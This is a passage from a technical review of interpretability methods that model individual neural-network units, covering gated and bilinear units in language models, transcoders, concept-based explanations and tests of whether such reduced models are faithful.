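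There was no consistent relation between a neuron's preferred and suppressive features, and a feature that suppressed one neuron often excited another. The researchers suggest that this could be selective normalization, in which particular features, rather than a broad pool, suppress the neuron. Their data don't establish the mechanism, and a linear fit to similarities can't distinguish subtraction from division. A direct test would be to show a neuron its two features together at several strengths and trace which mixtures produce each of two firing rates.

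## Units in language models

Most of the reduced models described so far take images as input. A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token's list by itself.

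A unit in a feed-forward layer takes the list x for one token as input and computes a single number. The layer multiplies that number by the unit's fixed output vector and adds the result to the token's list. Most models apply a form of divisive normalization to x before passing it to the unit.

### A unit with two filters

GPT-2, an older language model, has ordinary LN units with a smoothed rectification called GELU. Many newer models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, use gated units, which have two filters, a gate g and a value v:

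response = Swish(g · x) × (v · x), where Swish(t) = t / (1 + e^(−t))

Swish is close to rectification. Swish(t) is nearly t for large positive t and nearly 0 for large negative t, but it dips slightly below zero in between, to about −0.28. Swish(2) is about 1.76, so drives of 2 and 3 give a response of about 1.76 × 3, or 5.3.

| Gate drive g · x | Value drive v · x | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.3 |
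| 2 | −3 | −5.3 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.7 |
| −2 | −3 | 0.7 |
| −6 | 3 | −0.04 |

A rectified unit's activation is either zero or positive, but a gated unit's can be strongly positive or strongly negative. At an activation of 5.3, the gated unit adds a multiple of its output vector to the token's list, and at −5.3 it subtracts the same multiple. The texts that produce the highest activations therefore show only half of what the unit does. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that reversing the signs of both v and the output vector leaves the unit's effect unchanged, so which half counts as positive is arbitrary.

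When the gate drive is large and positive, Swish(g · x) is close to g · x, so the response is close to a plain product. For drives of 2 and 3, the product is 6 and the unit's response is 5.3. Like any product, the unit then resembles one excitatory and one suppressive squared subunit, with filters g + v and g − v. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats each gated unit as two detectors for this reason, one for each sign of the response. The approximation fails when the gate is closed. For drives of −2 and −3, the product is also 6, but the unit's response is 0.7.

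One can often naturally read g as a condition and v as the quantity that matters once the condition holds. In an example from Gerstner and Schütze, g detects that a verb should come next, while v and the output vector both stand for the word "review". The unit strengthens an existing guess of "review", but only where a verb fits. Across 12 models, they also found many units whose two filters are nearly at right angles but seem to represent the same concept. They call this double checking, because the unit needs two separate pieces of evidence before it responds strongly. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) offers a possible reason why gates help. It used synthetic data in clusters, each with its own rule for predicting the answer, and gated units learned the clusters and rules from fewer examples than ungated units did.

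Gerstner and Schütze found units for which the small responses from a weakly negative gate clearly matter. In the illustration, a weak prediction that the next word is not a verb would cause the unit to make "review" slightly less likely.

A gated unit is already about as simple a function of its input x as a reduced model gets, with two filters and one product. The hard parts are interpreting x, whose numbers have no obvious meaning, and working out how thousands of units add up to the layer's output. Researchers have therefore mostly tried to simplify whole layers. A layer's output along one chosen direction is a single number, so it can still be treated as the unit to model.

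### Replacing a layer with a polynomial

The simplest replacement is a linear map. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) computed the best linear map for every feed-forward layer of three small models. R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.996, with no consistent pattern across depth. Two models of the same size with the same GELU units had quite different R² profiles, so how linear a layer is depends on training as well as the type of unit. A high R² can be misleading because a few outputs with enormous variance can dominate it.

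Whipp's results also show that fitting a linear map by gradient descent can make a layer seem much more nonlinear than it is. On the second layer of GPT-2, a map trained this way reached an R² of only 0.25 after 3,000 steps, while the exact least-squares solution scored 0.95. Training is extremely slow because the layer's inputs vary much more along some directions than others.

Another way to test the linear map is to put it into the running model. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026), replacing a single layer of GPT-2 Medium with a linear map raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, by 1.6% for the least affected layer and 12.3% for the last one. In the larger Pythia-2.8B, the increase ranged from 1.9% for a middle layer to 513% for the first. A transformer's layers only add to a running total, so a small increase should be compared with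 the increase from deleting the layer altogether. Balogh also tried to predict which tokens need the nonlinear computation. A list of such tokens from one set of Wikipedia articles was almost useless on another set, because whether a token needed it depended on context. This makes it hard to pick out an easy range of inputs for a reduced model by word alone.

A quadratic approximation adds squares and products of the inputs. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived formulas for the best polynomial replacement of a layer, assuming that its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and covariance. Given that distribution, the replacement can be computed from the layer's weights without sampling. The calculation uses the same integration by parts that links the response-weighted average to the average gradient.

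For a single rectified unit whose drive s is a standard normal number, the best quadratic is about

0.20 + 0.5s + 0.20s²

The quadratic approximation explains 97% of the variance, compared with 73% for the linear part alone. It is badly wrong far from the centre, giving about 2.7 at s = −5, where the unit gives 0. Gated units are harder to approximate. If the two drives are independent standard normal numbers, the best quadratic is (v · x) × (0.21 + 0.5 g · x), which explains about 82% of the variance. It lacks the higher-order terms that flatten the response when the gate is closed.

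Belrose and Rigg tested their method on a network with one hidden layer of rectified units that classifies handwritten digits. Quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in its outputs. To check whether the approximations had found something the network relies on, they removed the four most important directions of the linear approximation from the images, and the original network's accuracy fell below 50%. Removing all ten reduced it to near chance, although people could still read the digits.

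They left transformers to future work, and the computation the method needs grows quickly with input size. An image of 784 pixels already has 307,720 squares and products. Even for these digits, the exact solution under a realistic input distribution took too much computation, so they finished the fit by training. Whipp's experiment is the closest test on language models. After fitting the best linear map, Whipp added a small set of products in the form of a bilinear term of rank 16. This raised R² by less than 0.01 in the median layer and by 0.13 at most, and very nonlinear layers gained no more than others. A full quadratic has far more products and could do better, but the result suggests that a few multiplications won't account for what a typical layer computes.

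### Layers designed to be quadratic

Another option is to train the language model with layers that are exactly quadratic. A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the Swish, so each unit computes (g · x)(v · x). Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, showed how to analyse such a layer from its weights alone. Along any output direction, the layer's output is a weighted sum of these products, which is the same as xᵀQx for some symmetric matrix Q. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the eigenvectors of Q, and the λ are its eigenvalues, then

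output = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

This is the fuller energy model from vision, and it is exact for every input. Subunits are excitatory where λ is positive and suppressive where it is negative. As with any squared subunits, other sets of filters would give the same output. The eigenvectors are the set whose members are orthogonal to each other, and Pearce and colleagues expect this restriction to make the eigenvectors harder to interpret when many of them matter.

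One of their examples comes from a six-layer model trained on children's stories. They looked at an output feature that is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to follow. Two eigenvalues stood out, 0.62 and −0.66. Let n be the strength of the negation and b the strength of earlier signals pointing towards a negative word. In an idealised version, the two eigenvectors measure the sum and the difference of n and b:

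output = 0.62 × ½(n + b)² − 0.66 × ½(n − b)²

The output is 1.24 when n = b = 1, but −0.02 when only one of them is present, because the two terms then nearly cancel. The feature therefore follows an all-of rule, in which a negation reverses the expected sentiment. This two-filter model had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's real activity, so it accounts for less than half of the variance.

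Pearce and colleagues chose this example because it was clear, but they also looked at features more generally in three language models. With two eigenvectors per feature, most correlations were above 0.75. They calculated these correlations only on inputs where the feature was active, and correlations were generally lower on inputs where it was inactive.

Leading models don't use bilinear layers, but switching to them may have little downside. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs trained language models with about 500 million parameters and found that bilinear layers learned about as fast as Swish-gated ones. Making attention polynomial as well required about 4% more data, though smaller models lost much more. Existing models may also be convertible. *Weight-Based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) reports that fine-tuning can turn the 1.1-billion-parameter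 TinyLlama into a bilinear variant.

Depth is a more serious obstacle, because each added bilinear layer doubles the number of inputs multiplied together. One layer gives products of two inputs, and ten give products of 1,024. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) avoids writing these products out by keeping the layers as linked tables of weights, which it uses to measure how similar two whole models are. This method does not give a short description of a deep unit. The field is also still small, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, discusses only three substantive works on interpretability.

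### Transcoders as shared subunits

Transcoders can replace layers in models that already exist. A transcoder is a much wider layer that a researcher trains to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, with only a few units active for each token. Along any output direction, its prediction is

w₁ f(k₁ · x + b₁) + w₂ f(k₂ · x + b₂) + …

where the k are filters and f keeps only the largest values, for example the top 64, and sets the rest to zero. This has the form of a subunit model in which every output shares the same pool of subunits. The pool is enormous (the Qwen-3 transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 units), but a reader only has to consider the few that are active on a given token. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, reconstructs a layer's activity from that same activity, so it does not model what the layer computes.

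Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders on several language models. They also introduced skip transcoders, which add a linear map from input to output so the sparse units only have to account for the rest. In Gemma-2-2B, replacing the layer with a skip transcoder raised the model's loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for a sparse autoencoder. The skip transcoder's units also scored as easier to describe in automatic tests.

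These scores don't show whether the transcoder's units correspond to anything in the original layer. To test this, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model whose true units they knew. Each of its feed-forward layers has 8,192 units, of which only eight are active at a time, and most of the units they checked respond to one recognisable thing. They gave a transcoder the same number of units and the same sparsity. Its output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the closest true ones, compared with 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder. That is an angle of about 45°, so many of the recovered vectors differed substantially from the true ones, even though the transcoder's prediction error was only about 1%. Fits to simulated retinal cells showed the same problem.

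Ordinary language models have no known answer, but Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the units of 13 public transcoders with those of the original layers. In most of the later layers, more than half of all transcoder activity came from units that nearly copy a single original unit. The other units had much weaker support. When the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, most of the units that reappeared were such copies. In a transcoder with a million units, only about 22,000 reappeared, close to the original layer's 20,480 detectors, counting each gated unit as two.

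They also compared gradients, which show whether a replacement responds to small changes in the input the same way the layer does. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The copied units alone scored the same, while all the other units together scored only 0.05.

These results suggest a simpler alternative to transcoders, keeping only the 50 or so most active original units for each token. With one trained linear map to correct the output, this preserved the language model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Transcoders still have an advantage for very specific features. Across 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder unit was most active on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the best original unit almost never was. For the colour red, the original layer used three polysemantic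 units, while the transcoder combined original units into a cleaner "red" feature. However, a transcoder unit that doesn't copy an original unit needs independent evidence before anyone treats it as part of the model.

### Predicting a unit from named concepts

A reduced model can also take concepts with names as its inputs. In the linear explanations of Oikarinen and Weng, the predicted response is a weighted sum such as

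2 × P(dog) + 1 × P(pet)

where P is the probability that the concept is present. An image with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 gives a prediction of 2.6. The method starts with a long list of concepts and gets the probabilities from human labels or from a model trained on images and text. It then selects up to ten concepts for each unit, adding one only if it improves the prediction enough. It fits the whole range of responses instead of only the strongest.

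Oikarinen and Weng evaluated the explanations by simulation. A second model uses the explanation to predict the unit's responses to new images, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true responses. In a stricter version, the predictions replace the unit's responses inside the network. The score is 1 if the network's loss on each image stays the same, and 0 if the replacement does no better than always using the unit's average. Their explanations scored more than three times as high on this stricter test as earlier ones. They tested only image classifiers. Their explanations are also weighted sums of concepts, which can't express a rule that requires several concepts at once. To explain a language-model unit that requires both a negation and a negative word, the sum would need the product of the two concepts as an extra input.

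Simulation was first used on units in language models. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-4 the five excerpts that most activated a unit and had it write a description. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the unit's activity on five to ten new excerpts. Oikarinen and Weng object that using one model for both steps can inflate the score, because a description based on a misunderstanding will still predict the activity well if the simulator has the same misunderstanding.

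Later studies used different examples and units. Paulo and colleagues wrote descriptions from 40 excerpts spread over ten levels of activity. For Gemma-2-2B, simulation scores averaged 0.44 for skip transcoder units and 0.35 for sparse autoencoder units. Even a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variance. Descriptions of ordinary units do worse. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe 100 units and then judge from each description whether the unit was active on new examples. It was right 60.5% of the time for an ordinary small model and 86.6% for their sparse one, compared with 50% for guessing.

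The range of activity makes a large difference here too. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the strongest activations of ordinary units were about as easy to tell apart as those of transcoder units, but that ordinary units became clearly harder to tell apart once they included weaker activations. A short description may therefore capture fairly well when a unit is most active but model the rest of its behavior poorly. Such explanations should pass the same checks as any reduced model.

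### What is missing compared with vision

Several things that make subunit models practical in vision have no direct counterpart in text. The convolutional subunit model saves most of its parameters by treating subunits as shifted copies of one filter. A transformer applies each feed-forward unit to every token, but the unit's input is a single token's list of numbers, which has no spatial order along which to shift a filter. Attention has already added information from earlier words to that list, weighting the words largely by content.

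A few families of units do resemble those in vision. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe units in Gemma 3 4B that are each most active at a particular number of characters into a line, much as each curve detector is most active at a particular orientation. This helps the model predict line breaks. Another group had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 units in one layer, whose responses repeat at regular intervals as the numbers increase. Removing the contributions of the matching transcoder units reduced the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. One tuning curve with a different centre or period for each unit might describe such a family compactly.

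The inputs are also harder to interpret and to vary. Pixels mean the same thing in every network, but the list x consists of features that the earlier layers learned, and a researcher has to explain those first. Text also can't be varied continuously, since a sentence can't contain half a negation. A researcher can still apply the iso-response method by adding a feature's direction to x at any strength, but some of the resulting lists might never arise from real text.

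Superposition also seems to be heavy. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate one of their sparse layers and found that each dense unit mixed about 150 sparse units. If units in larger models are similar, a model of one unit's behavior on all text would need many unrelated branches.

None of these studies fits a classical subunit model to the responses of a single language-model unit. The bilinear analysis has the right form but applies only to networks with bilinear layers, and transcoders approximate whole layers. A first attempt could use the addition or line-position units, whose relevant inputs are few and easy to vary. It would make sense to fit the gate and value drives separately, using features from a few layers earlier, and then multiply the two predictions as the unit does.

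## Testing whether a reduced model is faithful

A reduced model is faithful if it responds as the unit does over the stated range of inputs. Researchers judging someone else's reduction usually have only one score, most often explained variance or correlation. A model can score well on either and still fail to reproduce much of the unit's behavior.

### What the usual scores measure

Let a be the unit's response to an input, p the reduced model's prediction and m the unit's mean response. Explained variance compares the model's squared errors with those of always guessing the mean:

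R² = 1 − (sum of (a − p)²) / (sum of (a − m)²)

A perfect model scores 1, always guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse is negative. Correlation measures how closely a and p follow a straight line when plotted against each other. With q as the mean prediction and sd as the standard deviation, it is

r = (mean of (a − m)(p − q)) / (sd of a × sd of p)

Correlation does not depend on the scale of the predictions, but R² does. R² is at most the squared correlation, which it reaches when the predictions are optimally rescaled, so a correlation of 0.7 means the reduced model explains at most about half the variance. *NeuronScope* (2026), which describes a method for explaining polysemantic units in language models, scores faithfulness by correlation on held-out text.

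Neither R² nor correlation shows where a model's errors are, so a model can score well on both by fitting only the context that supplies most of a unit's variance. Suppose a unit responds with 10 to dogs, which appear in 1% of images, 1 to cars, which appear in another 5%, and 0 to everything else. A model that predicts 10 for dogs and 0 otherwise has an R² of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.98, although it ignores the context that activates the unit most often. On the images without dogs, its R² is about −0.05. It therefore helps to compute R² within each context or range of responses, as well as overall.

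### Sanity checks on the scores

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested 18 scores that researchers use, or could use, to judge verbal descriptions of units. For each unit, they took the correct concept and corrupted its labels in two ways. The Missing Labels Test deletes a random half of the labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds wrong labels at random until the total doubles, which makes the concept too broad. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in both tests, on real units and on simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly.

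| Score | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, cosine similarity | Agreement across all responses | Pass |
| F1, IoU, AUPRC | Overlap between active inputs and inputs with the concept | Pass |
| Recall | Share of active inputs that contain the concept | Fails Extra Labels |
| AUC | How well one ranking separates two groups of inputs | Fails Extra Labels |
| Correlation on a mix of top-activating and random inputs | Agreement, mostly for strong responses | Fails Extra Labels |
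| Precision | Share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit | Fails Missing Labels |
| Mean activation difference | Average response with the concept minus average without it | Fails Missing Labels |
| Accuracy, rank correlation | Agreement dominated by inactive inputs | Fail both |

Researchers measure recall when they show people a unit's top images and ask whether a description fits. The description "animal" gets perfect recall for a unit that responds only to pets.

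Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a unit is active on one input in 10,000, doubling the number of positive labels lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.9999. Adding many top-activating inputs to the sample makes correlation behave more like recall. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng think this is why explanations with correlations of at least 0.8 had low F1 scores in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

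R² was not among the 18 scores, but it should pass when predictions are well scaled, because it then equals r². Passing is only a minimum requirement. The dog model above misses some responses but still has an excellent correlation because those responses are weak.

### Held-out inputs and new kinds of input

The easiest test is to run the reduced model on new inputs of the same kind as those used to fit it. A good score rules out memorization, but the model could still have learned a wrong rule, because held-out inputs, such as new photographs, contain the same coincidental correlations as the ones used for fitting.

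Testing a reduced model on new kinds of input can reveal differences from the original that familiar inputs don't. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers compressed the vectors that its second attention layer compares during this search, keeping only the directions with the most variance. With four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the full one on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the full model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often disagreed with it.

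The strongest directions seemed to carry coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. Finer distinctions contributed little variance, but the model needed them for unfamiliar strings. This resembles the dog-and-car example, except that here ignoring part of the information had visible consequences.

A simplified model can also be more accurate than the full one. Making the layer attend to a single bracket, instead of spreading its attention, produced a model that matched the full one on most tests but was slightly more accurate on very deep nesting. Anyone using it to predict the full model's mistakes would have expected too few.

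These experiments simplified attention rather than single units, but the retina provides a similar case. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so experiments with simple bars and grids could never have revealed what they do. Someone judging a reduced model of a unit in an image classifier might ask for results on drawings or close-up textures, and narrow the range of images the reduced model is said to cover if it fails on them.

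### Inputs that make the models disagree

A researcher can also search for errors directly by starting from an image and adjusting it to increase |f(x) − g(x)|, where f is the unit and g is the reduced model. The same search can find images for which two rival reduced models predict different responses. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposed this approach for comparing networks as models of human vision. Cowley and colleagues ran a related test by showing adversarial images to V4 neurons.

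*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared six versions of one network using face images generated to make the versions disagree. One version matched people's judgments of these faces significantly better than the other five, and a second set of images gave the same result. The paper uses these scores only to compare models. The images are unusual by design, so the average error on them is a poor estimate of the error on ordinary inputs.

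A less extreme approach is to test many ordinary inputs and examine the worst results. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, did this for three published circuits in small language models. For each input, they replaced the activity outside the circuit with activity from a second, randomly chosen input. They then measured how far the circuit's predictions diverged from the full model's, on a scale where 0 means identical predictions:

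| Circuit's task | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst of a million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the year in which an event ended | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Name the next parameter of a function | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Work out who receives an object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The circuit for receiving objects did worst when the object was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. Other parts of the model may become active in those sentences. The year circuit's top prediction agreed with the full model's even in its ten worst cases. The divergences are probably higher than in the original studies partly because the second inputs were more varied. The absolute numbers therefore matter less than the difference between typical and worst cases.

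A modest sample is enough to detect fairly rare errors. If a researcher tests n random inputs, the largest error is at least as large as the true 99th percentile with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which exceeds 95% at 299 inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derived a tighter bound that uses the 99.5th percentile error in a sample of 1,049.

Testing a sample of inputs cannot guarantee how closely a reduced model matches the original unit on the worst input, and a search that finds no disagreement may have missed one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses mathematical verification to prove that a circuit stays within a set tolerance over a continuous range of inputs. Such proofs tend to need much more computation as networks grow, but they might be feasible for a reduced model of one early unit.

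### Putting the reduced model into the network

The stricter test that Oikarinen and Weng applied to their linear explanations is a substitution test, in which the model's prediction replaces the unit's response while the rest of the network runs as usual. With L as the network's loss on an image and the unit's mean response as the baseline, its formula is

score = 1 − (sum of |L with prediction − L original|) / (sum of |L with mean − L original|)

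The absolute values prevent improvements on some images from cancelling out damage on others. This matters because a simplified circuit can outperform the full network, as some pruned category circuits do.

For channels near the end of ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng's best explanations had an average correlation of 0.377 but a substitution score of 0.073. This gap is roughly what we would expect if the change in loss is proportional to the size of the error in the unit's response. The score should then be about 1 − √(1 − r²), which gives 0.074 for a correlation of 0.377. By the same formula, a model with an R² of 0.95 would score 0.78, so substituting it for the unit would still cause more than a fifth of the change in loss caused by substituting the unit's mean response.

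If a reduced model's output differs from the original unit's by e, the pre-activation of each connected unit in the next layer changes by e times the connecting weight. In later layers, nonlinearities and other units determine whether the error grows or fades. Measuring the change a few layers later and at the output shows which happens.

If a network barely depends on a unit, almost any substitute for that unit will pass a test based on the network's output. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports an example from a language model with built-in logical operations. Removing one unit's signal about whether a word is a function word or a content word changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a unit of loss. But removing the whole direction for that distinction from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. Many units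 carried the feature, so the network could do without any one of them.

The effect of a single unit may also be too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ranked units by their causal importance on two separate halves of a dataset. The rank agreement was 0.059 for single units, close to chance, and 0.781 for groups of about 100. A researcher should therefore first measure the effect of replacing the unit's output with its mean. If that effect is indistinguishable from noise, the substitution score is meaningless, and the researcher should measure the effect at a nearer layer or replace a group of units.

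### Replacing many units

Small errors can add up when reduced models replace many units. Suppose 100 units feed a later unit with weights of 1, and each model has a typical error of 0.1. Independent errors partly cancel and typically total about 1, but if they all have the same sign, they total about 10. Models fitted in the same way may well share a bias, such as underestimating strong responses.

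In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried this on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They replaced the layer with a transcoder of 32,768 units, of which 32 are active at a time. A larger language model then predicted each unit's activity from a one-sentence description. When they replaced every unit's activity with these predictions, Pythia's loss was about as high as if they had set the layer's output to zero.

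The main cause was false activations. The predictions were right for about 80% of inactive units, which left about 6,500 false activations alongside the 32 units that were really active. Even 99% accuracy would have left more than 300. The researchers adjusted the predictions so that each unit was active about as rarely as it should be, but this also removed many correct activations. Testing a unit only on inputs that activate it would miss most of this problem.

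Paulo and Belrose also measured the damage by finding the point in Pythia's own training at which it had the same loss. The loss with the transcoder alone matched that of Pythia after training on 25% of the data, and the loss with predicted activity matched that of Pythia after 10–15%.

### What an interpretable unit implies

A faithful, readable model of a unit doesn't show that the unit is important. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish several claims that researchers often conflate and that each need their own evidence: that a unit carries some information, that the network uses that information, and that the unit plays a particular role in the computation.

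Morcos and colleagues switched off units in trained networks and found that a unit's selectivity for a category was a poor guide to its importance. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) similarly challenge the use of linear classifiers to identify important units, because these classifiers favour highly selective units.

*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), however, describes experiments by Zhou and colleagues in which accuracy on particular categories depended mostly on a few units. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle also found that removing units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words caused specific recognition deficits.

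These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common categories, misclassifying every example of one category lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Removing a selective unit can therefore severely reduce accuracy on its own category while barely changing overall accuracy. The experiments with groups of units also avoid the redundancy that hides the effect of removing a single unit.

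Even when silencing a unit changes the network's output, the unit's role remains uncertain. Hu and colleagues give the example of a brain region in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing the region disrupts singing, but birds with permanent damage to it recover, apparently because sudden silencing also disturbs regions downstream. In language models, later parts can partly compensate for a removed attention head, so a small effect on the output can also be misleading.

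*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes some checks that take little compute and can be run before treating a set of units as special. One is to look for units outside the set whose activity correlates above 0.7 with that of a unit inside it. Another is to repeat the selection on resampled data and see whether the same units are selected. A third is to multiply the units' activity by 0, 1 and 2 and see how the behaviour changes.

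### Whether the intermediate steps must match

A reduced model could pass every test described so far and still compute its output through different steps from the network's. A substitution test replaces only the unit's output, so it doesn't test how the unit computes it.

On one view, a reduced model only has to match the unit's response. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* defines the goal of an explanation as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. A related view, which Joshi and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability, judges explanations by how well they serve a measurable purpose. A good argument for matching only the response is that a model that matched every step would be the full network again, so any useful simplification has to skip some steps, as when two squares replace 16 rectified units.

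Joshi and colleagues argue that accurate predictions don't show that a model has identified a mechanism people can manipulate. Several explanations can fit the same observations, and a correlation between two things doesn't show what changing one of them would do. A researcher who uses a reduced model to decide which earlier channel to edit may choose the wrong one if the model's steps differ from the network's.

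For example, suppose a unit always responds with the larger of two signals, a and b. One network might compute this as a + rect(b − a) and another as b + rect(a − b). A reduced model that takes the maximum predicts the responses of both units exactly. When a is 1 and b is 3, both units respond with 3. But switching off the rectified element lowers the response to 1 in the first network and leaves it at 3 in the second.

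The standard for a reduced model should depend on the claim made about it. If the claim is only that the model predicts a unit's responses over a stated range, matching those responses is enough. If the claim is that the unit detects dots by adding four corner signals, those signals must exist in the network, though the steps that produce them can differ. To test this, researchers can find a channel or direction that tracks each subunit, switch it off in the full model, and compare the change in the unit's response with the change the reduced model predicts. Hu and colleagues also recommend predicting what should stay the same, which helps rule out general damage to the network as the explanation.

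### Baselines and size

A reduction should beat some simple alternatives on the same inputs:

| Baseline | What a better score rules out |
|---|---|
| The unit's mean response | The model predicts nothing useful |
| An LN model with the same inputs | The subunits are unnecessary |
| The most similar other unit in the layer | The model captures only what the units have in common |
| The same kind of model fitted to shuffled responses | The model is flexible enough to fit anything |
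| The same kind of model fitted to a unit in an untrained network | The fit reflects the architecture and not what the network learned |
| A pruned circuit or plain small network of the same size | A more accurate reduction of that size is readily available |

Reports of a reduced model's accuracy should also give its size, since a complete copy of the full network would pass every test. Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, report both for circuits that stand in for AlexNet's output units. On new images, the circuits reached a substitution accuracy of 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the full network, at an average sparsity of 45.3%. Because "sparsity" can mean the share of weights removed or kept, the number of remaining weights is a clearer measure of size.

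The table below gives invented results for models of several sizes. Each model takes 200 numbers as input, and each subunit has 200 weights, an offset and an output weight.

| Model | Parameters | R², new photographs | R², drawings | Substitution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response | 1 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| LN | 202 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 4 subunits | 809 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 16 subunits | 3,233 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

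One way to summarize such results is to give the share of the LN model's unexplained variance that the subunit model explains. With four subunits, this share is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 63%. Sixteen subunits raise it to 75% but do worse on drawings, so most readers would be better off with the four-subunit model. If the 200 inputs come from an intermediate layer, the report should also give the size of the network that computes them, because the reduced model can't run without it.
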